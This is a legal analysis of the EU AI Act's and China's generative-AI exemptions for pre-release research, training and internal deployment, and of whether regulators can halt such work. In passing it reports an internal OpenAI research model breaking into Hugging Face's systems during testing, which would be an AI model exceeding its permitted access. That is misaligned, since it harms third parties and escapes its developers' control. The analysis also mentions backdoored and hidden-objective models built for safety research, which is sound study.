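# Research and pre-market exemptions in EU and Chinese AI law, and whether authorities can halt training or internal use

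## What the exemptions say and what a power to halt requires

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. China has no single counterpart. Its closest rules for products such as chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. The Interim Measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Developers do much of their most consequential work on a model before releasing it, so it matters whether a public authority in either place could still halt that work. Halting here means compelling a developer to stop a training run or to stop using a model inside the company.

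### From first experiments to release

Developing a frontier model, one near the limit of what current AI can do, starts with experiments. Researchers train many small models to compare data, designs and settings before committing to a large, expensive run. In that run, called pre-training, the model learns to predict text and other data, typically on tens of thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. The result is a set of weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned. In post-training, the developer makes this raw model useful, partly by showing it good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring process rewards success.

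Internal deployment comes next, when the company's own staff use the model, often to write code or run experiments, and sometimes as an agent that works through many steps by itself with access to company computers. Release is when outsiders get access, through an app or a programming interface, or by downloading the weights.

These stages overlap a good deal. Staff may work with an early version while post-training continues, and a company may keep a model in-house for months or permanently. A legal duty that starts at release can therefore take effect very late in a model's life or not at all.

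A regulator might want to act before a model is released for several reasons. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model, and a later order about its sale will not recover the copy. An agent with internet access can damage other people's systems during testing. A company that uses an unreleased model to help build its successor may pass hidden flaws on to the next model, or move faster than outsiders can follow.

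The EU legislature had reasons for holding back as well. Recital 25 of the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, reproduces on its website, gives them as support for innovation, respect for freedom of science and the wish not to undermine research. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the head of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they do not bind anyone by themselves.)

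### A law about products

European product-safety law focuses mostly on the point when a product is first supplied. A maker of toys or machines must meet certain requirements before supplying the product, and authorities then police what is on sale. The law largely leaves development to the maker. The AI Act follows this pattern. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says the Act classifies risk by a system's intended purpose, in line with existing product-safety law. The provider of a high-risk system must put it through a conformity assessment before it goes on the market or into service.

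Article 1(2) of the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER I*, lists rules on placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, but for general-purpose AI models it lists only rules on placing them on the market. Much of the later argument depends on this difference. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* gives the relevant definitions, using the text as amended in July 2026.

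An AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other systems. The weights alone are a model, but combining them with an interface through which someone can use them creates a system. The European Commission applies this reasoning to agents, which typically contain a general-purpose model and usually count as systems because they have some form of interface. By that reasoning, a developer that gives its engineers a chat window or coding tool to use its model has built a system.

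"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the Union market for the first time. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a free chatbot counts.

Putting into service applies to systems and has no equivalent for models. It means supplying a system for first use, either directly to a deployer (an organisation that uses the system under its own authority) or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

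A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. Read literally, this definition means that a company that has trained a model and done nothing further with it is not yet a provider.

The Act places heavier duties on providers whose models pose systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission presumes such risk once training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

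Suppose a company in California finishes training a model in March, gives it to its engineers in April, some of whom work in Dublin, and opens it to customers in Europe and elsewhere in September. In March the company has not supplied the model to anyone. In April the Dublin engineers are using, in the Union, a system that belongs to the company that made it, and whether that is "own use" for an "intended purpose" is disputed. In September the company clearly places the model on the Union market.

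### The words of the exemptions

Three provisions of the AI Act concern work before release. The first two are in *Article 2* (Future of Life Institute), which sets the Act's scope.

Article 2(6) exempts whole systems and models, along with their output, from the Act if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which somebody built them and put them into service. The word "sole" makes the exemption narrow. Recital 25 adds that any other AI system that may be used for research and development remains subject to the Act, so a commercial assistant is not exempt just because a laboratory uses it.

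Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The activity need not have a scientific purpose, and recital 25 confirms that the exemption also covers product-oriented work. The exemption has two limits. The work must still comply with other applicable EU law, such as data protection law. The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. For high-risk systems, such a test can last up to six months, with one possible extension of six more. A national authority must approve the test plan, but 30 days without a response counts as approval.

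Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model and excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". An excluded model is not legally a general-purpose AI model, so the duties for such models do not apply to it. Unlike Article 2(8), this exception refers only to placing on the market, not to putting into service.

Recital 97, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, comments on the same definition. A provider that builds its own model into its own system and makes that system available or puts it into service should be considered to have placed the model on the market. The model duties should not apply where a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect the rights of natural persons. Models with systemic risk, however, "should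 always be subject to the relevant obligations". The recital also repeats the exception for research, development and prototyping, but adds the word "sole" before "purpose", which Article 3(63) does not include.

The EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems and banned certain systems that generate intimate images without consent, but it did not change Articles 2(6) and 2(8). The definition in Article 3(63) is also word for word the same as in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a copy from before the amendment.

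China's exemption is shorter. The Interim Measures apply to the use of generative AI to provide services to the public in mainland China, for generating text, images, audio, video or other content. Article 2 exempts enterprises, research institutions and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology, so long as they "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public", according to the English translation in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), uses two terms in place of the three English verbs, 研发 (research and development) and 应用 (application or use), so the exemption expressly covers use. The April stage of the example, which is awkward in Europe, looks much simpler under these Measures because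 the test is whether the public in mainland China receives a service.

### When the rules began to apply

The EU dates below come from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, except for that of the amendment itself.

| Date | What took effect |
|---|---|
| 15 August 2023 | China's Interim Measures |
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's scope, definitions and first prohibitions |
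| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus amendment |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement powers over those providers, including fines |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Main requirements for high-risk AI systems, in two groups |

The Interim Measures are dated 10 July 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other bodies on 13 July, according to *Interim Measures of Generative AI Services Released* (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023).

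For a year, model providers in the EU had duties that the Commission could not enforce. *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, traces the gap to Article 113, which sets an early start date for the model duties but not for the rules on market surveillance, so those rules took the general start date of August 2026. The European Commission says that in the meantime its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. The Commission still regards these talks as its first tool. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the formal powers began on 2 August 2026, so any record of enforcement against model providers is only a few months old.

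### Four questions about any power to halt

An authority can halt a training run or a company's internal use of a model only if the answer to each of four questions is yes.

1. Coverage: does the law apply to the activity?
2. Notice: does the authority learn of the activity in time?
3. Order: may the authority order a stop?
4. Enforcement: can it make the order effective against a company whose computers are abroad?

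The exemptions limit what each law covers. Regulators normally have powers in order to enforce duties, so a company with no duties under a law usually has little to fear from the powers in it. But other laws may still apply to exempt activities. Article 2(8) leaves other EU law in place, and the Interim Measures rank below Chinese statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

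Whether an authority can halt a training run depends on how soon it is notified as well as on the law. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (a plausible figure for the generation released in 2022), performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and passes the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations after 250,000 seconds, or about three days. An authority that learns of a model at that point may still have most of the run ahead of it, but if it learns only at release, the run is already over. The Commission's position is that providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. Staff must then read and understand the notification, and *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them on its AI safety team. China's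 Interim Measures require security assessments and algorithm filings from certain services, which inform the authorities about those services but not necessarily about training.

An authority may know everything about a training run and still lack the power to stop it. The Commission lists its powers over model providers as requesting information, requesting access to a model for evaluation, requiring measures to reduce risk, imposing fines, and requesting a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, Chinese authorities can order corrections and, if a provider refuses or the case is serious, suspension of "the related services". A power to take a product away from customers does not automatically include a power to stop a computation in a data centre. The threat of a fine might still persuade a company to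 stop a run that no official could order it to stop. The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which comes to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

Enforcement is easiest against domestic companies, whose managers and often machines are within the authority's territory. This is the position of a Chinese authority facing a Chinese company, or the Commission facing the French developer Mistral AI. But many of the most capable models come from American companies that train them largely in the United States. The AI Act covers providers that place models on the Union market wherever they are established, but it does not give European officials access to a data centre in Texas. The Commission's leverage comes from a company's European revenue and customers, and it is weakest against a company that has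 neither. Under Article 20 of China's Interim Measures, when a service from outside mainland China breaks the rules, the internet regulator notifies the relevant bodies to take technical and other necessary measures. Blocking a service in this way keeps it from users in China but does not stop the computers running it abroad.

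## The view that the AI Act does not apply before release

On the narrowest reading of the AI Act, its rules for general-purpose models apply only once a company first supplies the model on the Union market. The company could therefore train a model of any size, and let its own staff use it for years, without any duties under those rules. If this reading is correct, the Commission cannot use its powers over model providers during training or internal deployment, however dangerous the model is.

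### The argument from the text

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers who place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and to providers who place general-purpose AI models on the market. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out a restrictive reading of this provision before arguing against it. On this reading, the drafters presumably meant the difference, since they wrote two triggers for systems and only one for models in the same sentence. Giving staff access to a model is at most putting it into service, so it would not bring the model's provider under the Act.

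The definition of a provider likewise includes putting into service only for systems, so a company that trains a model and keeps it to itself is not the provider of that model. The duties for general-purpose models in Articles 53 and 55 and the fines in Article 101 fall on providers, so they do not apply to the company for that model. The definition applies to each model separately, so on this reading a developer that already sells an older model is the provider of that model but not of its unreleased successor.

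Article 3(63) also excludes pre-release research models from the definition of a general-purpose AI model. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg, Meinel and colleagues, 2024) remarks that this exclusion exists "for some reason" on top of the one in Article 2(8). The overlap is puzzling, but the two provisions exempt somewhat different things. Article 2(8) covers activities, and a training run is clearly a development activity. Article 3(63) exempts the model itself, including when researchers query a finished but unreleased model to plan experiments. Such a model cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk either, since that is a subclass of the same category, so the threshold of 10^25 operations does not apply to it.

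For training, all these provisions support the view that the Act does not apply before release. Even some people who want the Act to cover internal deployment agree. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, but it lists experimentation, pre-training and post-training before any deployment as outside the Act under Article 2(8). Pistillo is more cautious in the 2026 chapter and says the exemption could cover all of these activities or only some.

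The argument is weaker for internal deployment. Suppose the company gives its unreleased model to its lawyers, or to engineers who maintain the payroll software. That is not research, development or prototyping, so Article 3(63) does not obviously help, and it is hard to call it development activity under Article 2(8). The restrictive reader has to fall back on the claim that nobody has placed the model on the market. Article 2(8) also stops protecting a system once the company puts it into service, and a chat tool for employees may well be such a system. (Recital 97 may then bring in the model inside it, which is the core of the opposing view.)

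In the earlier example of the Californian company, the training that ends in March falls outside the Act on each of these grounds. The engineers' use of the model in Dublin in April falls outside the model rules only if "placing on the market" keeps its ordinary meaning and the tool they use does not change the status of the model inside it.

### Why the line is at release, and how it got there

Applying the Act only from release makes sense if one thinks of the model as a product. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Position*, describe the arrangement as relative freedom to experiment, on condition that the product complies when the company sells it. Under Recital 25, the exclusion for development does not affect the duty to comply once the resulting system reaches the market or goes into service. Wernick and Meding add that, in practice, companies have to plan for compliance while they are still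 developing. The Act can therefore influence the training of a model meant for European customers without applying to the training itself. It gives a company much less reason to change a model that it means to keep in-house.

There are also practical reasons for this view. Developers throw away most of their experimental models, and documenting each one to the standard of a commercial release would cost a great deal for little benefit. In *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) say it would be practically impossible to check a model's compliance all the way back to its origin once it leaves the research exemption.

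The wish to support innovation is probably the main reason for applying the pre-release exclusion to frontier developers, since the exclusion also covers product-oriented work. Freedom of science is another reason for the exclusion, and the EU treaties commit the Union to strengthening its scientific and technological base, but this reason fits a university laboratory better than a company preparing its next product.

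The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had neither a general research exemption nor rules for general-purpose models. Wernick and Meding note that the Commission had not reviewed the likely effect on academic research, and that several groups of scholars criticised the early drafts for lacking research exemptions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed two exemptions in December 2022. One, for systems built and used solely for scientific research, became Article 2(6). The other covered any research and development activity on AI systems, with no cut-off point. The European Parliament's position of June 2023 exempted such activity only before a system reached the market or went into service, and did not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The final Article 2(8) is close to the Parliament's version.

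The rules for models entered the Act separately. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that the Council and the Parliament proposed them. In its 2023 position, the Parliament wanted providers of what it called foundation models to comply before making a model available on the market "or putting it into service". The negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, and the Act that followed in June 2024 kept the market trigger for models but dropped the one for putting them into service. The negotiators also added models to both research exemptions, which had mentioned only systems in earlier versions.

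This is arguably the best evidence for the restrictive reading, because the legislators had a wider trigger available and did not use it, but it is not conclusive. Pistillo speculates that they may have seen no need for it, since recital 97 already treats a model inside a company's own working system as marketed. Both exemptions also began as rules about systems, before the model rules took their final shape, so the history is weak evidence of what anyone thought should happen to a frontier model that a company uses internally for half a year.

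### How far its supporters go

Few people assert the restrictive reading in full. Most of those who come near it say something weaker, and the differences matter.

The Chinese legal commentator Zhang Ying comes closest to this view in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (roughly, "When unreleased AI models come into the law's view"), an article published on the news site Huxiu in September 2026. She argues that the definitions of a general-purpose model, a provider and placing on the market together mean that the duties on documentation, training-data summaries, model evaluation, incident reporting and cybersecurity presuppose a model on the market. She places an OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test outside these definitions, because OpenAI used it only for internal research and never planned to release it.

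Zhang's conclusion is milder than her premises. She writes that the Commission could still designate an unreleased research model as posing systemic risk, and that there is "substantial room for legal interpretation" about whether a provider's duties fully apply to testing before release. The summary above the article, however, describes unreleased models as excluded from the Act. Her premises and conclusion seem hard to reconcile, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose AI models. If Article 3(63) removes research models from that category, the Commission cannot designate them. Zhang also thinks lawmakers wrongly imagined a finished object, whereas developers mostly build frontier models by further training existing ones, and a model still in development can already act with considerable autonomy.

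Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, raises doubts about how far the Act reaches before release but does not say that unreleased models fall outside it. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes him as calling the Act "product legislation", built around placing on the market and putting into service. He told her that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office can use its powers while a company is still testing a model, and that using them before release "raises complex interpretive questions".

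Some broader statements also support this view. Wernick and Meding quote a page on the Commission's digital strategy, according to which the Act does not apply to any research, testing or development before marketing or operation. They also cite the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero for the view that the Act largely does not apply to research. Neither statement was specifically about frontier models, and the Commission now holds that duties for the most advanced models begin with the large pre-training run. Still, the Commission's general description of the exemption is at least evidence that the restrictive reading is natural.

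### Could internal AI research count as science?

If the opposing view is right, a company that gives its staff an in-house system has put that system into service, and Article 2(8) no longer exempts it. Article 2(6) still might, if the company "specifically developed" the system or model for scientific research and put it into service for that purpose alone. A company that uses AI to do AI research therefore has an incentive to describe that work as scientific research.

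The exemption's wording makes that difficult. Pistillo takes it to require a model or system built for research and used for nothing else. On this reading, a model used both to run experiments and to draft contracts doesn't qualify. Neither does a commercial model used by a research team, because it wasn't developed specifically for science. Wernick and Meding also consider the exemption very narrow. They say it covers in-house scientific work and direct supply to a research collaborator, but not publishing the system.

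There are two possible ways around this. The first is Recital 109, which seems to exempt people who merely use a general-purpose model for scientific research, whatever its developer built it for. Pistillo rejects this argument because, under EU case law, a recital cannot override an article. The second is harder to dismiss. Because Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", a company might wrap an ordinary general-purpose model in a purpose-built research agent and claim the exemption for the agent alone. Pistillo leaves this open.

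The larger problem is that the Act does not define "scientific", though recital 25 contrasts scientific with product-oriented research. Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which draws a similar distinction and exempts scientific research from some obligations. REACH defines scientific research as experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Guidance from the European Chemicals Agency describes work at laboratory scale, with precautions that limit the exposure of people and the environment, such as restricting access to qualified staff and collecting the waste. Product-oriented research is scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance. It can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production, such as when a company scales up a manufacturing process.

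Pistillo draws two criteria from this, scale and purpose, and applies them to AI. He classes as scientific the "model organisms" that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden backdoor and then applied safety training to see whether the backdoor survived. In another, they trained a model with a concealed objective so that auditors could look for it. He also includes mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a model performs. OpenAI, for example, trained models similar to its older GPT-2 with most of their weights forced to zero, which made their internal workings easier to disentangle. Another example is a model that Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute built to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies.

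His examples of product-oriented research are reinforcement learning pipelines that patch vulnerabilities in current AI systems, and ways to make better use of the processors that run those systems. More generally, he would include any work aimed at improving or scaling AI capabilities, products or the training process.

Pistillo doubts how far the analogy goes. Some projects that are clearly scientific are very large. The paper announcing the Higgs boson from the ATLAS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider had around 3,000 authors. Advanced AI may make more projects of that size possible, and the EU may want to encourage them. The General Data Protection Regulation, which also has special rules for research, does not mention scale when it describes scientific research, and explicitly includes applied and privately funded work. But a test based on purpose alone would be unclear. For example,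 a research system might invent a new learning method that is published as general knowledge and that the company then uses as the basis for its next model.

Another weakness of the analogy is that REACH's one-tonne limit settles many cases by itself, whereas Article 2(6) contains no comparable figure for computing power or anything else. The idea of controlled conditions is easier to apply to AI. Pistillo suggests that scientific research may get lighter treatment partly because an accident in a properly controlled experiment should do less harm. If so, a research agent with open access to the internet would have a weak claim to the exemption, whatever its purpose.

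Company research laboratories are hard to classify. Wernick and Meding point out that units at Google and Meta do work much like that of universities, and that one commentator accepts that Google Health could sometimes qualify as scientific. They also warn that reading the exemptions too generously would dilute companies' obligations. Bizzaro and Napolitano object to the whole approach because it relies on a division between commercial and non-commercial research that no longer matches how people develop AI.

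Still, the use that worries regulators most, having an unreleased model design and train a more capable successor, is clearly product-oriented research by Pistillo's criteria because it enhances AI capabilities. To rely on Article 2(6), a company would need a model built only for science and kept away from its product work, but a developer would generally use its best model internally to advance that work.

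## The view that internal use already brings a model under the AI Act

Engineers usually use a model through a chat window or coding agent and rarely work with its weights directly. On the opposing reading, a company that gives them such a tool has arguably put an AI system into service for its own use. If so, the Act applies from that day, and recital 97 may extend it to the model as well as the system.

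Pistillo (2025) makes the fullest case that internal use already brings a model under the AI Act, though he also sets out the objections and calls the question open. He wrote the memorandum, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, for Apollo Research in December 2025 and revised it the following month. The Act never mentions internal deployment, so he has to build the argument from its definitions. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The answer can matter for a long part of a model's life. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it.

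### Four routes into the Act

The own-use route relies on Article 2(1)(a), which covers providers who put AI systems into service, including for "own use in the Union". Pistillo points out that the definition of an AI system does not distinguish between customers and staff, that the provider's home country is irrelevant, and that a developer who intends a system for internal use has given it an intended purpose. So a developer that gives staff in an EU office access to an internal tool has put it into service.

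This is the strongest of the four. The words "own use" clearly cover a bank that builds a credit-scoring system and never sells it, and it is hard to see why an AI developer's internal tools should be treated differently. The one weakness is that the Act takes a system's intended purpose from the provider's own documents, and a tool that researchers put together quickly may have none. A company's lawyers could argue that the Act does not cover such a tool, though a company is unlikely to escape the Act simply by not writing documentation.

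The argument based on "placing on the market" depends on reading that term broadly. The supply must be part of a commercial activity, which the Act does not define, so Pistillo takes a meaning from other EU sources. The Commission's Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context, and a 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation counts goods that a trader uses in its own business. On that basis, giving a system or model to one's own staff might count as placing it on the market.

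Pistillo himself doubts this route, the only one of the four he clearly marks as strained. It departs from the natural meaning of the phrase and would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. The drafters also used different words for the two, "on the Union market" for the first and "in the Union" for the second. The Blue Guide is also an awkward source to rely on, because it generally treats a product made for the maker's own use as not placed on the market, though it notes that some EU laws expressly cover own use. The AI Act expressly covers own use for systems but not for models.

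Under Article 2(1)(b), the Act also covers deployers established or located in the Union, wherever the system's maker is. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer's technical staff in the EU who use a coding agent built overseas, and suggests that the staff could be deployers. The company seems the better candidate, since employees normally use such tools under their employer's authority. The deployer argument is sound but has limited effect, because most deployer duties concern high-risk systems, which a coding agent is unlikely to be, and the duties for general-purpose models fall on providers.

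The output route has the longest geographical reach. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", and recital 12 counts predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs. Pistillo imagines a company that builds a highly capable system abroad, uses it there to speed up AI research, and shares the results with staff in the EU, who use them without ever using the system itself. He finds it reasonable to read the Act as covering this case. Taken literally, though, the provision is very broad. It would cover an American company's internal system if an employee emailed a memo drafted by the system to the Paris office. A court might well interpret it more narrowly.

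Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendment left the wording of Article 2(1)(a) unchanged, so legislators did not use it to settle whether internal use brings a model under the Act.

### From the system to the model inside it

The argument also depends on the Act covering the model inside the internal system, because the Commission's powers over model providers concern general-purpose models. Article 2(1)(a) covers those models only when a provider places them on the market. According to Recital 97, once a provider puts a system containing its own model into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".

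Pistillo considers this more persuasive than directly stretching the meaning of "market". Companies tend to use their most capable models internally, and these are usually general-purpose models. To do useful work, such a model needs tools, permissions and a way to receive instructions, which together make it part of a system. One of his examples is AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. The company reported that AlphaEvolve had improved the efficiency of its data centres, chip design and AI training, including the training of AlphaEvolve's own underlying models. If Google put that system into service for its own use in the Union, under recital 97 it also placed the system's Gemini models on the market, even if nobody outside the company had access.

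This reading also limits the exclusion of research models in Article 3(63). The exclusion covers models only "before they are placed on the market", so it ends once a model counts as placed there under the recital. Only a model that the company has not yet built into a working system remains excluded. Pistillo thinks this leaves little room for an exemption, since companies normally build a model into a system before they release it.

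Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose. Excluding internal general-purpose models, and the systems that contain them, would leave the Act covering internal systems built on weaker, narrower models while exempting those most likely to pose systemic risk. That would be strange, but a defender of the restrictive reading can accept that the rules for systems apply to every internal tool and deny only that the rules for models apply as well. Pistillo also mentions that some commentators regard the model duties as a light version of the system duties, in which case a gap in the model duties might be less surprising.

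### How much a recital can do

Pistillo cites a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, case C-215/88, to show that a court may use recital 97 to interpret the articles. In the same sentence of that judgment, the court said that a recital cannot itself be a legal rule. Later judgments add that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from the provisions of a law. Pistillo uses those later judgments to reject an argument from recital 109 that would have widened the exemption for scientific research. They would also defeat his own argument if recital 97 contradicts the articles instead of explaining them.

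There is a decent case that the recital explains the Act's provisions. The Act does not define "supply", but its definition of putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use", so a company can evidently supply something to itself. A model that staff in the EU use for their employer's business is then at least arguably supplied for use in the course of a commercial activity. The recital also shows directly what the legislators intended, and EU courts give weight to a law's purpose.

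One argument against this view is that the drafters included "own use" in the definition for systems but left it out of the definition for models. They also dropped the Parliament's wider trigger for models, which recital 97, read this way, would largely restore. The recital's phrase "should be considered" also weighs against the view, because one usually deems a thing to have happened when, strictly speaking, it has not.

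Whether internal use is enough hardly matters for a chatbot with outside customers, because the company is supplying the model to the market in the ordinary sense. If only employees use the tool, however, the model duties depend almost entirely on the recital. No court has ruled on the question, and a company could make a serious case that the duties don't apply.

### Purely internal processes

Recital 97 makes an exception to its rule for purely internal processes, but only if they are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises meetings for the accounts department would probably qualify. One that screens job applicants would not, because it affects their rights. Nor would one that checks customers' requests to a commercial chatbot, because the service depends on it.

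Under the next sentence of the recital, models with systemic risk are "always" subject to "the relevant obligations". The natural reading is that the exception for internal processes never covers these models, however trivial the use, since it is otherwise hard to see why the sentence is there. A company could reply that an obligation is "relevant" only if the Act already applies to the model, so the sentence adds no new trigger. This reply is weaker if the company has used the model in a system, because the recital then already treats the model as placed on the market.

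The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) treat internal uses that fall outside the exception as placing a model on the market. Their examples of placing a model on the market include offering it through downloads, programming interfaces or chatbots, but also using it in-house for processes that are essential to what the company supplies to others or that affect the rights of natural persons in the Union. In the Commission's view, a company can therefore place a model on the market without giving any outsider access to it.

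Pistillo cites this example in support of the market route but quotes only the words "used for internal processes". The example covers internal use only under the conditions that follow those words. Another paragraph of the guidelines repeats recital 97's rule about a provider's own system without these conditions. The two passages are consistent if the exception is read as lifting the duties without changing the model's status. The Commission's list does not separately address systemic-risk models in purely internal use, where clarity would be most useful.

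The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, subject to an assessment of each case. They are therefore good evidence of what the Commission would argue against a company, but weaker evidence of what a court would decide.

Andrš (2026) takes the same side in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, an article for Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. She starts from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which, according to OpenAI, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. She argues that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act, and that companies cannot assume otherwise. She considers the question especially important for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems create new versions of themselves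 entirely autonomously, because this often happens through internal deployment.

Her modest conclusion seems right as a warning to companies, but it would be harder to show that the Act definitely applied to the model in her example. Engineers who use an agent every day have plainly put it to work, but a research model being tested may still be in development. In that case, the exclusions for development apply unless the company had already put the model into service in some other way.

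### A coding agent in California and Dublin

One case shows the differences between the routes most clearly. A US company trains a model in Texas using more than 10^25 operations. It builds the model into a coding agent, uses the agent for six months and never sells it. At first only engineers in California have access.

During that period the own-use route fails because the company is not using the system in the Union, and the market route fails because it has supplied nothing on the Union market. The deployer route fails too, unless a sales office in Dublin makes the whole company a deployer "located within the Union". That would be a strained reading when nobody in the office uses the agent.

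The remaining route is through the system's output. If the agent writes code in California and the Dublin office runs it, the company is a deployer outside the EU whose system's output is used in the Union, and on a literal reading the Act applies to the system. But the duties on model providers still don't apply, because Recital 97 requires the company to have made the system available on the market or put it into service, and "putting into service" for own use means using the system itself in the Union, not just its output. So the output route, though the broadest, doesn't give the Commission its powers over model providers.

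If the engineers in California use the agent to help build a successor model, and the company sells that model in Europe, the successor as a whole does not seem to be the agent's output. The code the agent writes is content, and therefore an output, but the successor is also the product of data, chips and many people's decisions. Even if a court treated the successor as the agent's output, that would bring the agent under the Act as a system, not the model inside it.

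The Commission's guidelines offer another possible argument for the California period. In their example of internal processes, the words "in the Union" follow the rights of natural persons but not the product or service. On its own, the example could cover processes anywhere in the world that are essential to a product. But it illustrates a definition that requires supply on the Union market, so the Commission would have to argue that the product's European customers provide the link to that market. That argument would rely heavily on one example in a non-binding document.

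In month four the company gives its engineers in Dublin access, and both the own-use route and the deployer route then apply. The company might object that the computation still happens in Texas, and Pistillo accepts that it is unclear how a court would interpret "in the Union". The user's location seems the better test. According to the Blue Guide, putting into service happens at the first use within the Union by the end user. A test based on server location would also let almost any online service avoid the rule by hosting abroad. The exemption for systems built solely for scientific research would not cover an ordinary coding agent.

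From then on, if the argument from recital 97 is right, the company has placed its model on the Union market, even though it has never had a customer for it. Cutting off the Dublin office's access in month five might not undo this, because the Act defines placing on the market as the first making available, which is a single event. The company would avoid the problem by never giving the office access. For a company whose research staff are mostly in the United States, keeping unreleased models away from European employees may be a small inconvenience compared with falling under the model rules.

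The Dublin engineers may work for an Irish subsidiary, which is a separate legal person. Under the guidelines, a developer places its model on the market when it first makes the model available to a downstream actor on the Union market. If the subsidiary counts as a downstream actor, the company has supplied its model to somebody else in the Union, and the Commission would not need to rely on own use. However, the Commission was presumably thinking of suppliers and their business customers, and the Act does not clearly settle how to treat companies within one group.

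### Whether building a successor is "essential"

On the natural reading of "always", the exception for internal processes probably does not help the company, because the model in the example exceeds 10^25 operations. If that reading is wrong, or if the model is smaller and the Commission has not designated it, the outcome depends on what the agent does. The Act does not define "essential", and the Commission repeats the word without explaining it.

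An agent that maintains internal payroll software is not essential to any product, but one that keeps a paid online service running probably is, if the service would soon fail without it. An agent that helps build the company's next commercial model is somewhere in between.

The agent could be called essential because the successor is a product for third parties, and the company may be unable to build it without the agent, or at least to build it in that form and at that speed. But developing a product is different from providing it. The company could perhaps have hired more engineers or used a different agent, and it may retire this one before the first customer gets access to the successor. Also, if every tool that helps to make a product were essential, a company that only sells AI models would have few purely internal processes left, and the exception would cover very little.

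A sensible test would be how far the product depends on the model. An agent that designs the experiments, writes most of the code and chooses the training data is much harder to replace than one that fixes small errors in training code. Under this test, a company comes closer to being covered as it hands more of its research to the agent. That fits the concern about models building their own successors quite well, but the test is inferred from one word in a recital, and a company could reasonably contest it.

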